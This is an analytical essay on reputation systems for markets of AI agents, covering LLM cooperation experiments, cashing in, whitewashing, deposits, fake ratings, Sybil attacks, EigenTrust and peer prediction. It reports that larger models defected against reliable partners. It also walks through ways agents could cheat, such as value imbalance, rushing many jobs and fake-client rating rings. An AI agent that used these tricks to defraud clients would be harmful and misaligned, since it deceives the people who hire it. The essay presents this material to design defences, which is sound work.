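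Newcomers still did badly. After an agent changed groups, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave an established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. Agent A would face the same difficulty if it had a verified name but no history.

When Chen gave familiar candidates new names and hid their groups, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer link the candidates to their past conduct.

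When the history showed a group member cheating, 14 of the 15 models gave nothing to that member and treated the rest of the group almost as before. This is fair to the others, but it would be a mistake if the whole group ran on the same faulty software.

These results support earned trust, at least among stronger models, but the conditions were favourable. The agents had experienced the candidates' generosity themselves, whereas the buyer has only other clients' reports about B. Generosity is also easier to recognise than competence, and "Blue" is a much weaker label than the name of a well-known company with something to lose. Chen also found that rewording the prompt changed the size of the effects by about 2 points on small and mid-sized models, so GPT-4o's margin of 1.3 is not very informative.

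### From small games to open markets

The experiments suggest that an agent won't necessarily use a history well just because it is in the prompt. Small models ignored the history until they had to summarise it separately, and larger ones defected against partners with good records. Results were better when agents wrote explicit judgements of each other or could choose whom to deal with.

For a choice like the buyer's, it would be safer to do part of the weighing outside the model. An ordinary program could calculate B's and C's scores, compare them with the threshold for the job, and show the model only the agents that pass. The model would still read the details, for example to check whether B's two failures involved long lists. The score check would prevent a persuasive offer from getting an unreliable agent hired, though it couldn't correct inaccurate ratings.

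The games are simpler than an open market, mostly in ways that make reputation look more effective. Players keep their names for the whole game, whereas in a market an agent with a bad record may return under a new name. Apart from gossip, the records are accurate because the experimenters' software writes them. A history covers three, five or ten rounds rather than hundreds of varied jobs.

Other differences from markets put reputation at a disadvantage in CoopEval. A player had to deal with whichever partner it got, and reputation was its only protection in the reputation condition. A buyer in a market can refuse to deal, start with a small job, or combine a record with a contract, the arrangement that worked best in those games. The 32 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for markets, and neither is the near-perfect cooperation that Ren and colleagues achieved.

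An experiment would be more useful to the buyer if researchers had a model choose between B and C many times, with real differences in the quality of their work. The researchers could vary the records, company names and confidence of the offers independently, and pay the model's operator according to the results. They could then measure how many extra good jobs it takes to outweigh a famous name or a better sales pitch.

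## What stops an agent from cashing in its reputation or starting again under a new name?

B's record of 98 good jobs helps a buyer predict how the next job will go. It also gives B's operator a reason to keep the agent honest, because buyers will stop hiring an agent they know has cheated. Fraudsters can defeat this incentive by cashing in, which means building a good reputation and then cheating once the gain is large enough. They can also whitewash, which means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Whitewashing makes cashing in more attractive, because a fraudster who can get a new name for free loses little by ruining the old one.

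Suppose an agent earns 1 per round from honest work. Its operator values income one round from now at 0.95 of its value today, income two rounds from now at 0.95², and so on. The figure of 0.95 is the operator's discount factor, which is lower for an operator who is short of cash or plans to leave the market soon. If the agent cheats, buyers shun it, and the operator brings it back under a new name that earns nothing for ten rounds. The present value of the lost income is

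0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6

Cheating is profitable only if it brings in over 7.6 more than the agent would have earned honestly in that round. This threshold changes a lot with the operator's patience and with how long an agent under a new name has to wait for work.

| Discount factor | Rounds without income under a new name | Present value lost by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 7.6 |
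| 0.95 | All future rounds | 19 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 3.6 |

If new names are free and there is no waiting period, the operator loses nothing by cheating, so any gain makes it worthwhile. Even lifelong exclusion wouldn't deter an operator who could sell a stolen customer list for 30. These figures also assume that every theft becomes known. If only one in four does, ten idle rounds deter only thefts worth less than 1.9. The calculations apply to an operator who cares about income, whether or not the model that runs the agent responds to such losses.

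### Enough partners must know the record

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) shows how widely a reputation must be known to sustain cooperation. Its model is a donation game like the one Zhu and colleagues gave to language models. Helping a partner costs c and gives the partner a larger benefit, b. Players almost never meet the same partner twice, so the only reason to help is that others may hear about it.

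The simplest version has two strategies. Defectors never help. Discriminators refuse to help anyone who they know refused the last time, and they help everyone else. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation. Cooperation can last only if

q > c / b

where q is the chance that a player knows a partner's reputation. Among discriminators, refusing to help saves c now, but with probability q the next potential helper knows about the refusal and withholds b. Helping is therefore the better choice when q × b is greater than c. If help costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, players must know the reputations of more than a quarter of their partners.

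The average number of future rounds must also exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c). In this example, that threshold is 3 if players know half of their partners' reputations and 11 if they know 30 per cent.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups when agents learn about each other by observation. In one set of simulations, where about ten onlookers saw each decision, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. A public record avoids this problem if buyers check it, because any buyer can look up any agent. In other simulations, cooperation broke down after players who helped everyone became common, because defectors could exploit them. Buyers who hire without checking records would support dishonest agents in the same way.

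### What a good name was worth on eBay

Keeping an honest reputation also has to earn an agent more than starting again under a new name would. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured this difference with John Swanson, a postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. Swanson made matched pairs of lots of old postcards and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which under one of seven new names he had created. He gave all buyers the same service.

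Across 198 pairs, Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots under the established name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from just below zero to almost 19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from returning customers who recognised his name and remembered his service.

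On a typical $15 lot, the premium is about $1.20. A seller who took payment for one lot, sent nothing and started again under a new name would lose the gain within about a dozen sales. The new names in the experiment collected up to 17 positive ratings without visibly catching up, so this fraud probably wouldn't pay. But a seller who did the same with 50 lots in one week would not lose the gain until more than 600 sales later. Resnick and colleagues could not say whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest, because they did not know how much a cheat could earn or how long rebuilding a reputation would take.

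They also tested whether complaints hurt a new seller. They gave three of the new names one or two complaints and had Swanson sell another 35 matched pairs. The names with complaints sold 14 lots, compared with 16 for the clean ones, and their prices were no lower. The sample is small, but the researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing page, which a complaint barely changed.

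Buyers would have benefited from looking further. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had a clean record, compared with 2.5 per cent if the seller already had one such rating. A marketplace for agents should therefore display failures prominently, above all for agents with short records, because a cheat can keep trading under the same name if buyers overlook its failures.

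### The dues that newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* how much cooperation can survive when anyone can get a new name for free. They describe a woman who invented illnesses to win sympathy in online support groups. When one group found her out, she joined another and started again. In a group for parents of premature babies, a similar deception led members to demand proof from newcomers, and the suspicion put off some genuine parents.

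Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other player scores -1. Partners change every round, and everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, a share α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Nobody can tell a real newcomer from a veteran who has just defected and changed names.

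If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against a partner who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because an offender can return under a new name and receive the cooperation given to newcomers. Players could instead all threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection. That would work among perfect players, but one malicious player or mistaken keystroke would end cooperation across the whole community.

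A more robust convention requires newcomers to cooperate with veterans in good standing, but entitles the veterans to defect against them in some rounds. The veterans defect just often enough that a player gains nothing by cheating and returning as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans must defect in about 58 per cent of rounds. Each such defection takes 2 points from the newcomer and gives the veteran only 1 extra, so their combined score falls by 1 point.

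Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does substantially better. In a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, the highest average payoff that players can sustain is

1 − α / (2 − α)

per round, compared with 1 if names are permanent. With a tenth of players leaving each round, this is about 0.95, so most cooperation survives. But any convention that comes close to this limit must also rely almost entirely on veterans defecting against newcomers. The proof applies when names cost nothing and fewer than three in ten players leave each round.

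Averaged over everyone, the loss is small, about half a point in a lifetime that yields ten. It is harder on an honest agent such as A, which bears it at the start, when its operator may have the least money. A might clean its first lists at a discount or deliver them before getting paid. Friedman and Resnick mention an online market for playing cards where the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. In their model, discounts waste less than confining newcomers to trivial jobs, because someone else gains what the newcomer gives up. A buyer who fears a leak would still be wise to start A on a trivial job.

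Dues also protect incumbents from better competitors. If A runs on a newer model and cleans lists more accurately than B, A may still have to work at a loss for weeks while B charges full price. Dues also favor large companies, which can pay them for dozens of new agents, over small developers, who may be unable to pay them for one.

An entry fee for each name would let buyers trust newcomers immediately, but it has the same bias. Friedman and Resnick imagine a community where the wealthy mind losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as the poor do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and re-entering would cost a poor player the equivalent of more than 100 points. A poor player gains at most 10 points from a lifetime of membership, so the fee would keep all poor players out.

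### A pseudonym that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. It works through a blind signature, a way of signing something without seeing it:

1. The player creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The player sends the disguised key to an intermediary, with a signature that proves the player's real identity.
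3. The intermediary checks that this person has not already received a pseudonym for the community, and signs the disguised key.
4. The player removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

Other players can then verify that the key is its holder's only permanent pseudonym, but even the intermediary cannot tell whose it is. Players may still use ordinary names, which others distrust. Choosing the permanent pseudonym is therefore a promise not to abandon one's record. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they establish a record.

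The scheme requires somebody to check real identities, and Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that a cheat could borrow other people's. Companies make this problem worse, because an operator can set up several subsidiaries and request a pseudonym for each. Registering with the Agent Name Service wouldn't prevent this, because an operator can buy as many domain names as it likes. A marketplace would have to trace subsidiaries to their owners, which would also make it harder to run many fake identities at once.

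The size of the community each pseudonym covers also matters. If one pseudonym covers every marketplace, a bad record follows an operator everywhere, but competitors can also piece together all of its business. Separate pseudonyms for list cleaning and medical research would protect confidentiality but give a cheat a fresh start in each field.

### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

An agent with a better reputation has more business to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal, because clients entrust more to it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a model to find out which effect is stronger.

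One model represents a reputation as two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good the ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume of business clients give the agent. In the numerical examples, volume is the square root of level × maturity, so excellent ratings attract little business if there are only a few.

In each round, the agent can work honestly or cheat. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume and preserves its reputation, but it has to spend money on quality to keep its ratings up. If it cheats, it takes a much larger share of the volume once, then pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market with almost no reputation. The agent chooses whichever option has the higher total value, including discounted future income.

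Gatta and colleagues assume that the fee is 6 per cent of volume, that a cheat can take 70 per cent, and that re-entry costs 0.05. The deposit is a stake proportional to the agent's volume, and each unit set aside costs the agent 0.03 per round in lost returns. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reputation that changes very slowly, their formulas give the following values.

| Volume (maximum 1) | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
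|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 10% of volume | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 10% of volume | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Without a deposit, the agent stays honest until its volume passes about 45 per cent of the maximum, then cheats. An agent with a level of 0.9 reaches this point when its maturity is only 0.22. With a deposit of 10 per cent, cheating is unprofitable at every volume, though only narrowly at full volume.

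Whether temptation grows with reputation depends on a simple comparison. Without a deposit, it grows when

share a cheat can take > fee ÷ (1 − discount factor)

The right-hand side is the value of all future fees on one unit of volume. Here it is 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so success makes the agent more dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.95 it would be 1.2, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable. The paper links the discount factor to how often clients arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to be honest than one that gets a large job twice a year.

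Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, without assuming that reputations stay constant. Larger deposits and more patient agents generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating pays. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, a deposit of 30 per cent eliminated cheating. The simple formula was almost exact when new information had a weight of 0.1 per cent in each round, but less accurate at weights of 10 or 20 per cent.

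The computer results also showed that cheating is generally less attractive to an agent that has to start again than to one that can keep its name with a damaged rating, because the long record attached to that name continues to attract clients. Under the beta formula, B's score falls by less than 0.01 each time it cheats a client, so a buyer with a threshold of 0.90 would go on hiring B until it had cheated eight more. A marketplace should therefore close the account of an agent that has provably stolen something, instead of counting the theft as one more bad job.

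### What deposits cost honest agents

A deposit alone can deter an agent from cheating, but it is expensive. In the example above, the deposit would have to be about 61 per cent of the agent's volume if the agent cared nothing about future business. Because its reputation is also at risk, 10 per cent is enough. The smaller deposit costs an honest agent 5 per cent of its fees in lost returns, compared with 30 per cent for the larger one.

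Deposits can also reduce the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues proved that, among agents that always stay honest, a higher deposit never raises spending on quality and may lower it. The deposit makes each unit of business less profitable, so agents have less reason to invest in the ratings that attract more business. They recommend setting the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

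If setting money aside is very expensive, a larger deposit can make the temptation to cheat rise faster as the agent's reputation grows. Under the model's assumptions, this doesn't widen the range in which cheating pays. Gatta and colleagues suggest that extreme deposits might widen it, but leave that case for later work.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that every act of cheating has consequences. A real deposit deters cheating only if somebody can establish fault, and an honest agent may lose its money if that judgment is wrong. Friedman and Resnick therefore saw an advantage in entry fees, which don't require an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

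*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based markets, suggests that agents could offer their reputation as collateral because they start with no other assets. It also proposes permanent, signed records of misbehaviour. These records add little protection when names are free, since a cheat who plans to abandon its name already expects to lose the reputation attached to it. Money that the operator would lose by changing names would give a lender more security.

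### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on a large one

An agent can build its reputation through many small, honest sales and then cheat on a very large one. This trick, known as value imbalance, works because many scoring formulas give every sale the same weight. It appears in a catalogue of sellers' tricks that Kerr and Cohen published in 2006, which *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) summarises.

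An agent that did 50 honest jobs worth $10 each and then stole from a client on a $1,000 job would see its beta score fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. If the marketplace weighted outcomes by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested, and counted $10 as one job, the theft would reduce the score to 0.34. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) applies the same idea to a seller who honestly completes five sales worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. Its formula cuts the seller's reputation by more when the sale is larger.

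Weighting by value helps the next client but not the one who lost $1,000, and it doesn't hurt a cheat who was going to change names anyway. *ReputationPro* (2013) therefore argues for judging a record against the coming transaction. A client with a $1,000 job would then see that the agent has never handled one worth more than $10.

Clients can protect themselves directly by capping the amount an agent could steal. If an agent earns $100 per round and would lose 7.6 rounds of income by cheating, the cap should be no more than $760. A $500 deposit would raise that limit to $1,260. If names are free and new ones get work immediately, the cap should equal the deposit.

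The cap has to cover all of the agent's open jobs together. Kerr and Cohen also describe a trick that exploits the delay before ratings appear. An agent could accept twenty jobs in an hour, each below the cap, and cheat on all of them before the first client complains. No single client can see the total, so a marketplace or a shared register has to keep it.

Delayed payment removes much of the gain from such a rush. The client pays a third party, which passes the money on only after the client has accepted the work. The delay also makes payments worth less to honest agents. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting five rounds reduces a payment's value by about 23 per cent unless the money earns interest. Delay also works poorly when the agent can steal something other than its fee. For example, B could clean a customer list perfectly, collect its payment and sell a copy of the list a year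 later.

An operator about to leave the market has no future income to protect, so only a deposit, a withheld payment or a lawsuit can restrain it. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers stay honest to the end because they can sell their good name when they leave. But clients may then hire a stranger based on somebody else's record.

These penalties depend on somebody discovering the theft. Suppose B's operator would lose 7.6 in future income and a deposit of 5 if a client caught it selling a list, but clients discover only one such sale in four. The expected loss is about 3.2, so selling a list for 4 is profitable. If the marketplace plants enough invented customers in the lists to catch three sales in four, the expected loss rises to about 9.5 and the same sale becomes unprofitable.

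## How do fake identities and false ratings distort reputation scores?

Deposits and the prospect of losing future work deter B's operator only if B's score falls when B behaves badly. An operator can distort scores by inventing clients, trading praise with other agents or filing complaints against rivals. Honest clients also distort scores when they don't report bad work or call mediocre work good.

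The beta formula, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), shows how much each of these matters. In the table below, the buyer requires a score above 0.90. B has 98 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and C has 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones except where stated.

| Manipulation | Example | Honest score | Distorted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise through fake identities | C's operator invents nine satisfied clients | 0.864 | 0.903 |
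| Collusive praise | C joins a ring of ten agents, and each praises the other nine | 0.864 | 0.903 |
| False complaints | A rival files nine complaints against B | 0.971 | 0.892 |
| Retaliation | C did 18 good jobs and 6 bad ones, but four unhappy clients say nothing for fear of a bad rating in return | 0.731 | 0.864 |
| Upward drift | Clients rate half of all bad jobs as good | B 0.971, C 0.864 | B 0.980, C 0.909 |

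False complaints do the most damage per rating. An agent needs about nine honest successes to offset each one and keep a score of 0.90. Newcomers are the most exposed. A single false complaint lowers the score of an agent with nine good jobs and no bad ones from 0.91 to 0.83.

Fake clients and a praise ring raise C's score by the same amount, but a marketplace would need different methods to find them. A strict identity check could reveal that one operator runs all nine fake clients. The members of a ring may be separate businesses with real customers, and they would all pass the check.

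### Evidence from human markets

eBay used to let the buyer and seller rate each other after a sale, and whoever waited could read the other's rating first. A seller could therefore answer a complaint with a complaint. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied this in *Engineering Trust* (2013) and tested two remedies in laboratory markets. One hid both ratings until each side had posted, and the other added a rating that only buyers gave. Both made the ratings more informative and trade more efficient.

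In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016) that buyers became more satisfied once the risk of retaliation was gone, but sellers did not leave in greater numbers, so existing sellers probably improved their service. However, such a rule also stops sellers from warning each other about bad customers. If C's client sent a corrupted file and then complained about the result, the next agent to work for that client would not find out.

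Ratings can also drift upwards until they carry little information. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers, in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, found that nearly 95 per cent of the properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. Some of these ratings may reflect good hosts, but they give guests little help in choosing between them. Markets where language models do the rating may have the same problem, because most of the gossip in the experiment by Ren and colleagues was positive.

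In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Each reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price. The fake reviews raised the products' ratings for a while and had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped paying, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products, which suggests that sellers used the method mainly to promote poor products rather than to get good ones noticed. The reviewers were real people who had made real purchases, so checking their identities or requiring proof of purchase would not have exposed them.

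### Why fake identities are hard to keep out

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many fake identities to gain influence in a system. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the participants in a large network can't reliably prevent this unless an authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

A buyer could test strangers itself instead of relying on an authority. One computer can send messages under any number of names, so the only convincing test is a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the buyer could send each stranger a different puzzle that takes a lot of computation and give them all one minute to solve it.

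The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest client, so an operator with a thousand times as much computing power can solve a thousand puzzles within the minute and pass as a thousand clients. If the buyer tests clients at different times, even a weak computer can pass as any number of clients, because it can finish one puzzle before it starts the next.

The buyer could also accept newcomers when others vouch for them. If it requires five vouchers, an operator that gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If 100 honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with a single weak computer can present a different identity to each group of five and collect enough vouchers for 20 identities.

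Excluding fake identities without an authority would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to test everyone at the same moment. The number of participants required to vouch for an identity would also have to exceed the number of bad participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look even less realistic for AI agents, since an operator can rent extra computing power by the minute.

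The authority can vouch for identities without checking passports. Douceur points out that a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses. A marketplace that requires a domain name relies on domain registrars in the same way, although this only adds the price of a domain to each fake identity.

### Can a formula make fake identities useless?

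Douceur's result concerns whether fake identities can enter a system. A marketplace might tolerate them if its scoring formula gave them no influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, investigated which formulas could do this.

In their model, every participant is a point in a network, and every rating is an arrow from the rater to the participant it rated, weighted by how good the rating is. A reputation function uses the whole network to give each participant a score. An attacker may add any number of fake participants, invent ratings among them, and divide the ratings it has honestly earned among its identities, but it can't create ratings from honest participants. The function is Sybil-proof if none of the attacker's identities can catch up with a participant who ranked above the attacker before the attack.

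A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the participants are. If two participants swapped all their arrows, they would also swap scores. Adding up everyone's ratings is symmetric, and so is the basic form of PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by their links.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. Suppose D has the highest score in a market and E has a low one. E creates a fake copy of every participant and copies all the ratings between them. The market now has two identical halves. D's copy has the same pattern of ratings as D, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. E controls the copy and therefore shares first place without doing any work.

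E would not always need so many fakes. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function protects the ranking even if the attacker can add only one identity.

### Measuring trust from a starting point

The proof does not apply if the function also takes account of who is asking. A buyer that has hired agents in the real half of E's market has never dealt with anyone in the fake half, and no honest rating connects the two halves. A function that starts from the buyer's own experience can therefore tell D from the copy. Such a function is asymmetric because it gives the buyer's position more weight than anyone else's.

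Maximum flow, for example, treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the rating's weight, and measures trust in an agent by how much water could flow from the buyer to that agent. Suppose the buyer gives two former partners a weight of 5 each, and those partners give E weights of 2 and 1. E's score is 3. If E creates a thousand fake agents that give each other ratings of any weight, none of them can score above 3, because any water that reaches them must first pass through the two pipes into E.

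But E can improve its rank by lowering the scores of others. Suppose the buyer gives E a weight of 3 and D a weight of 1, and E gives D a weight of 3. E's score is 3 and D's is 4, with 1 coming directly from the buyer and 3 through E. If E withdraws its rating, D's score falls to 1 and E moves ahead. Loiseau accordingly lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it protects both. This example contradicts that claim if an attacker is allowed to change the ratings it gives.

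Stannat and colleagues identify a more serious weakness: the limit applies to each fake separately. A thousand fakes can each have a score of 3, for a total of 3,000. If a score of 3 is enough to get a small job, E can cheat a thousand clients. A marketplace could prevent this by reserving some of the pipes' capacity for every open job, so that E's identities together can never put more at risk than honest participants have vouched for.

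Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar, a system for online marketplaces that applies maximum flow to the network of past successful sales. This suits buyers with some history. A new buyer has no connections in the network and has to borrow somebody else's starting point, such as the marketplace's own list of reliable agents, which means relying on assumed trust again.

### EigenTrust, step by step

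Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, built such a shared starting point into the formula. They wanted to help users of file-sharing networks avoid people who answered every request with a fake file. Their method gives each participant, or peer, one score that everybody uses:

1. Each peer subtracts its bad experiences with every other peer from its good ones, and counts any negative result as zero.
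2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings add up to 1. This stops a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. The system gives all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers.
4. Each peer passes its trust on to the others in proportion to its ratings of them.
5. In every round, the system also returns a fixed share of all trust, a, to the pre-trusted peers. It repeats the last two steps until the scores stop changing.

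As a formula, where p is a peer's share of the pre-assigned trust:

new score = (1 − a) × sum of (each rater's rating × that rater's current score) + a × p

Take a network with three peers, P, Q and R, of which only P is pre-trusted.

| Rater | Experiences (good, bad) | Ratings after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q: 8, 2; R: 5, 1 | Q 0.6, R 0.4 |
| Q | P: 5, 0; R: 7, 2 | P 0.5, R 0.5 |
| R | P: 4, 0; Q: 2, 5 | P 1, Q 0 |

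With a = 0.2, the scores develop like this:

| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.096 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.311 | 0.246 |
| Final | 0.502 | 0.241 | 0.257 |

In round 2, for example, R receives 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.200 + 0.5 × 0.480) = 0.256.

The final numbers are shares of the network's trust, so a buyer can't compare R's 0.257 with a threshold such as 0.90. Step 1 also treats R's five bad experiences with Q the same as no experience at all. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, adds that a peer's score grows with the number of its transactions, so the method tends to pick experienced peers, who may not be the most reliable.

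### What protects EigenTrust from fakes

Suppose R creates a fake peer, S, and each gives its whole rating to the other. Trust that reaches either of them then keeps circulating between the two. The outcome depends on a and on who is pre-trusted.

| Situation | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake, a = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | – |
| R adds S, a = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| No fake, a = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.17 | – |
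| R adds S, a = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| R adds S, a = 0.2, R is pre-trusted instead of P | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With a = 0, R and S would eventually hold all the trust. Regularly returning trust to P limits them, and returning a larger share limits them more. But a larger share also makes the scores depend more on the choice of P and less on how peers behave. If the designers mistakenly pick R as the pre-trusted peer, the honest peers end up with no trust.

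R also benefits here from having earned some honest ratings. If P and Q had never had a good experience with R, no trust would reach R or S, however highly R and S rated each other.

In the original simulations of EigenTrust, Kamvar and colleagues used a network of 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. Good peers sent bad files by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When 40 per cent of all peers belonged to a malicious group whose members rated only each other, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. The attackers sent only bad files, so they had little chance of earning good ratings from honest peers, which helps to explain the difference.

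In a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, the attackers did the most harm when they sent good files half of the time, which made 28 per cent of downloads bad. It was more efficient for attackers to divide the work, with some sending only good files and using the reputation they earned to vouch for others that sent only bad ones. These groups had to supply about 400 good files to place 5,000 bad ones, while attackers that each sent both kinds had to supply more than 1,000.

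Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and report that malicious groups gain a lot of trust without them. They suggest choosing very few, but leave open how to choose them well. They also concede that an attacker could flood the network with new identities and use each one once. In their design, a tenth of downloads come from peers with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance, and the attacker's fake peers would supply nearly all of these. They propose making newcomers read distorted text in an image, but current AI models can do this.

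In a simulated market, Traupman found that a single fake identity measurably raised an attacker's own score, and 50 fakes more than doubled it. Pre-trusted members had far more power to abuse the system. Fakes that they created and vouched for had on average nine times the reputation of other members' fakes, and the pre-trusted member lost only about 5 per cent of its own score.

Traupman attributes this partly to Cheng and Friedman's theorem, because every user sees the same EigenTrust scores. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because the function is not symmetric, as swapping P and R changes the result. The example with S shows that asymmetry alone isn't enough to stop fake identities.

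In a market for AI agents, the pre-trusted peers would probably be the marketplace's own agents and those of a few well-known companies. Every other agent's earned trust would then depend on the marketplace's assumption that those peers are trustworthy.

### Paying raters to be honest

A marketplace can also give raters a reason to tell the truth. Loiseau describes the peer-prediction method, which pays a rater according to how well its report predicts another client's report on the same agent.

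Paying raters just for agreeing with each other would not work. Suppose half of all agents are careful and satisfy 85 per cent of their clients, while the other half are careless and satisfy 45 per cent. A client whose job went badly will suspect that the agent is careless, but will still estimate a 0.54 probability that the next client will be satisfied, so it would earn more by reporting a good job.

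Peer prediction turns a client's report of "good" into a forecast that the next client will be satisfied with a probability of 0.71, and a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.54. The client's payment is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next client's actual report, plus a constant to keep the payment positive. Before the constant is added, a client who received a bad job earns −0.69 on average for an honest report and −0.76 for a false one, while a client who received a good job earns −0.60 for an honest report and −0.67 for a false one.

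This holds only if the next client is honest. If every client reports "good" regardless of what happened, each earns −0.34, which is more than they would earn by being honest. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, and strangers may find it hard to coordinate. An operator who controls two fake clients wouldn't have that difficulty, and could collect the payments for both false reports. A small bonus for honesty also wouldn't stop a client from lying if its supplier refunds the whole price in return for praise.

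### What the other defences cost

If a marketplace accepts ratings only after a verified transaction, people can't post them for free. But an operator can still hire its own agent through a fake client and get the payment back, minus the marketplace's fee. If C's operator buys nine $10 jobs this way and the fee is 5 per cent, raising C's score above 0.90 costs $4.50. If the higher score brings C $100 of extra profit, the marketplace would have to charge more than $11 per job to make the fraud unprofitable, which is more than an honest agent earns from a $10 job. Verifying transactions also requires the marketplace to record who hired whom, which clients may want to keep private.

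Medians limit the effect of extreme ratings. If 11 honest clients give an agent 60 points out of 100 and five fakes give it 100, the average rises to 72.5 but the median stays at 60. Twelve fakes would raise the median to 100, so this works only while the fakes are a minority. The median is also useless when clients can only rate an agent "good" or "bad", since B and C would both have a median of "good".

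A cap on how much each rater counts stops a rival from gaining extra weight by filing nine complaints under one name, but it doesn't stop a rival that uses nine names. It also penalises agents with a few loyal clients. If B had done its hundred jobs for only four clients and each client counted once, its score would be only 0.83 even if all four were satisfied.

Caps and medians would work better if everyone had a single identity, which proof of personhood tries to ensure. World ID, for example, photographs a person's irises and turns the images into a unique code. The system handles sensitive biological data, excludes anyone who can't or won't take part, and relies on whoever runs the scanners to be the authority that Douceur showed was needed. As with Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms, a cheat could borrow other people's codes. Most clients in a market for agents will be agents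 themselves, so the marketplace would have to count the people or companies behind them. Otherwise, a company with 500 employees could have 500 votes.

Marketplaces can also look for linked accounts, such as groups that praise each other but have few ties to anyone else. The Spanish social network Tuenti tried a similar approach, ranking accounts by their connections to trusted ones. About 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension, whereas only about 5 per cent of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints were fake.

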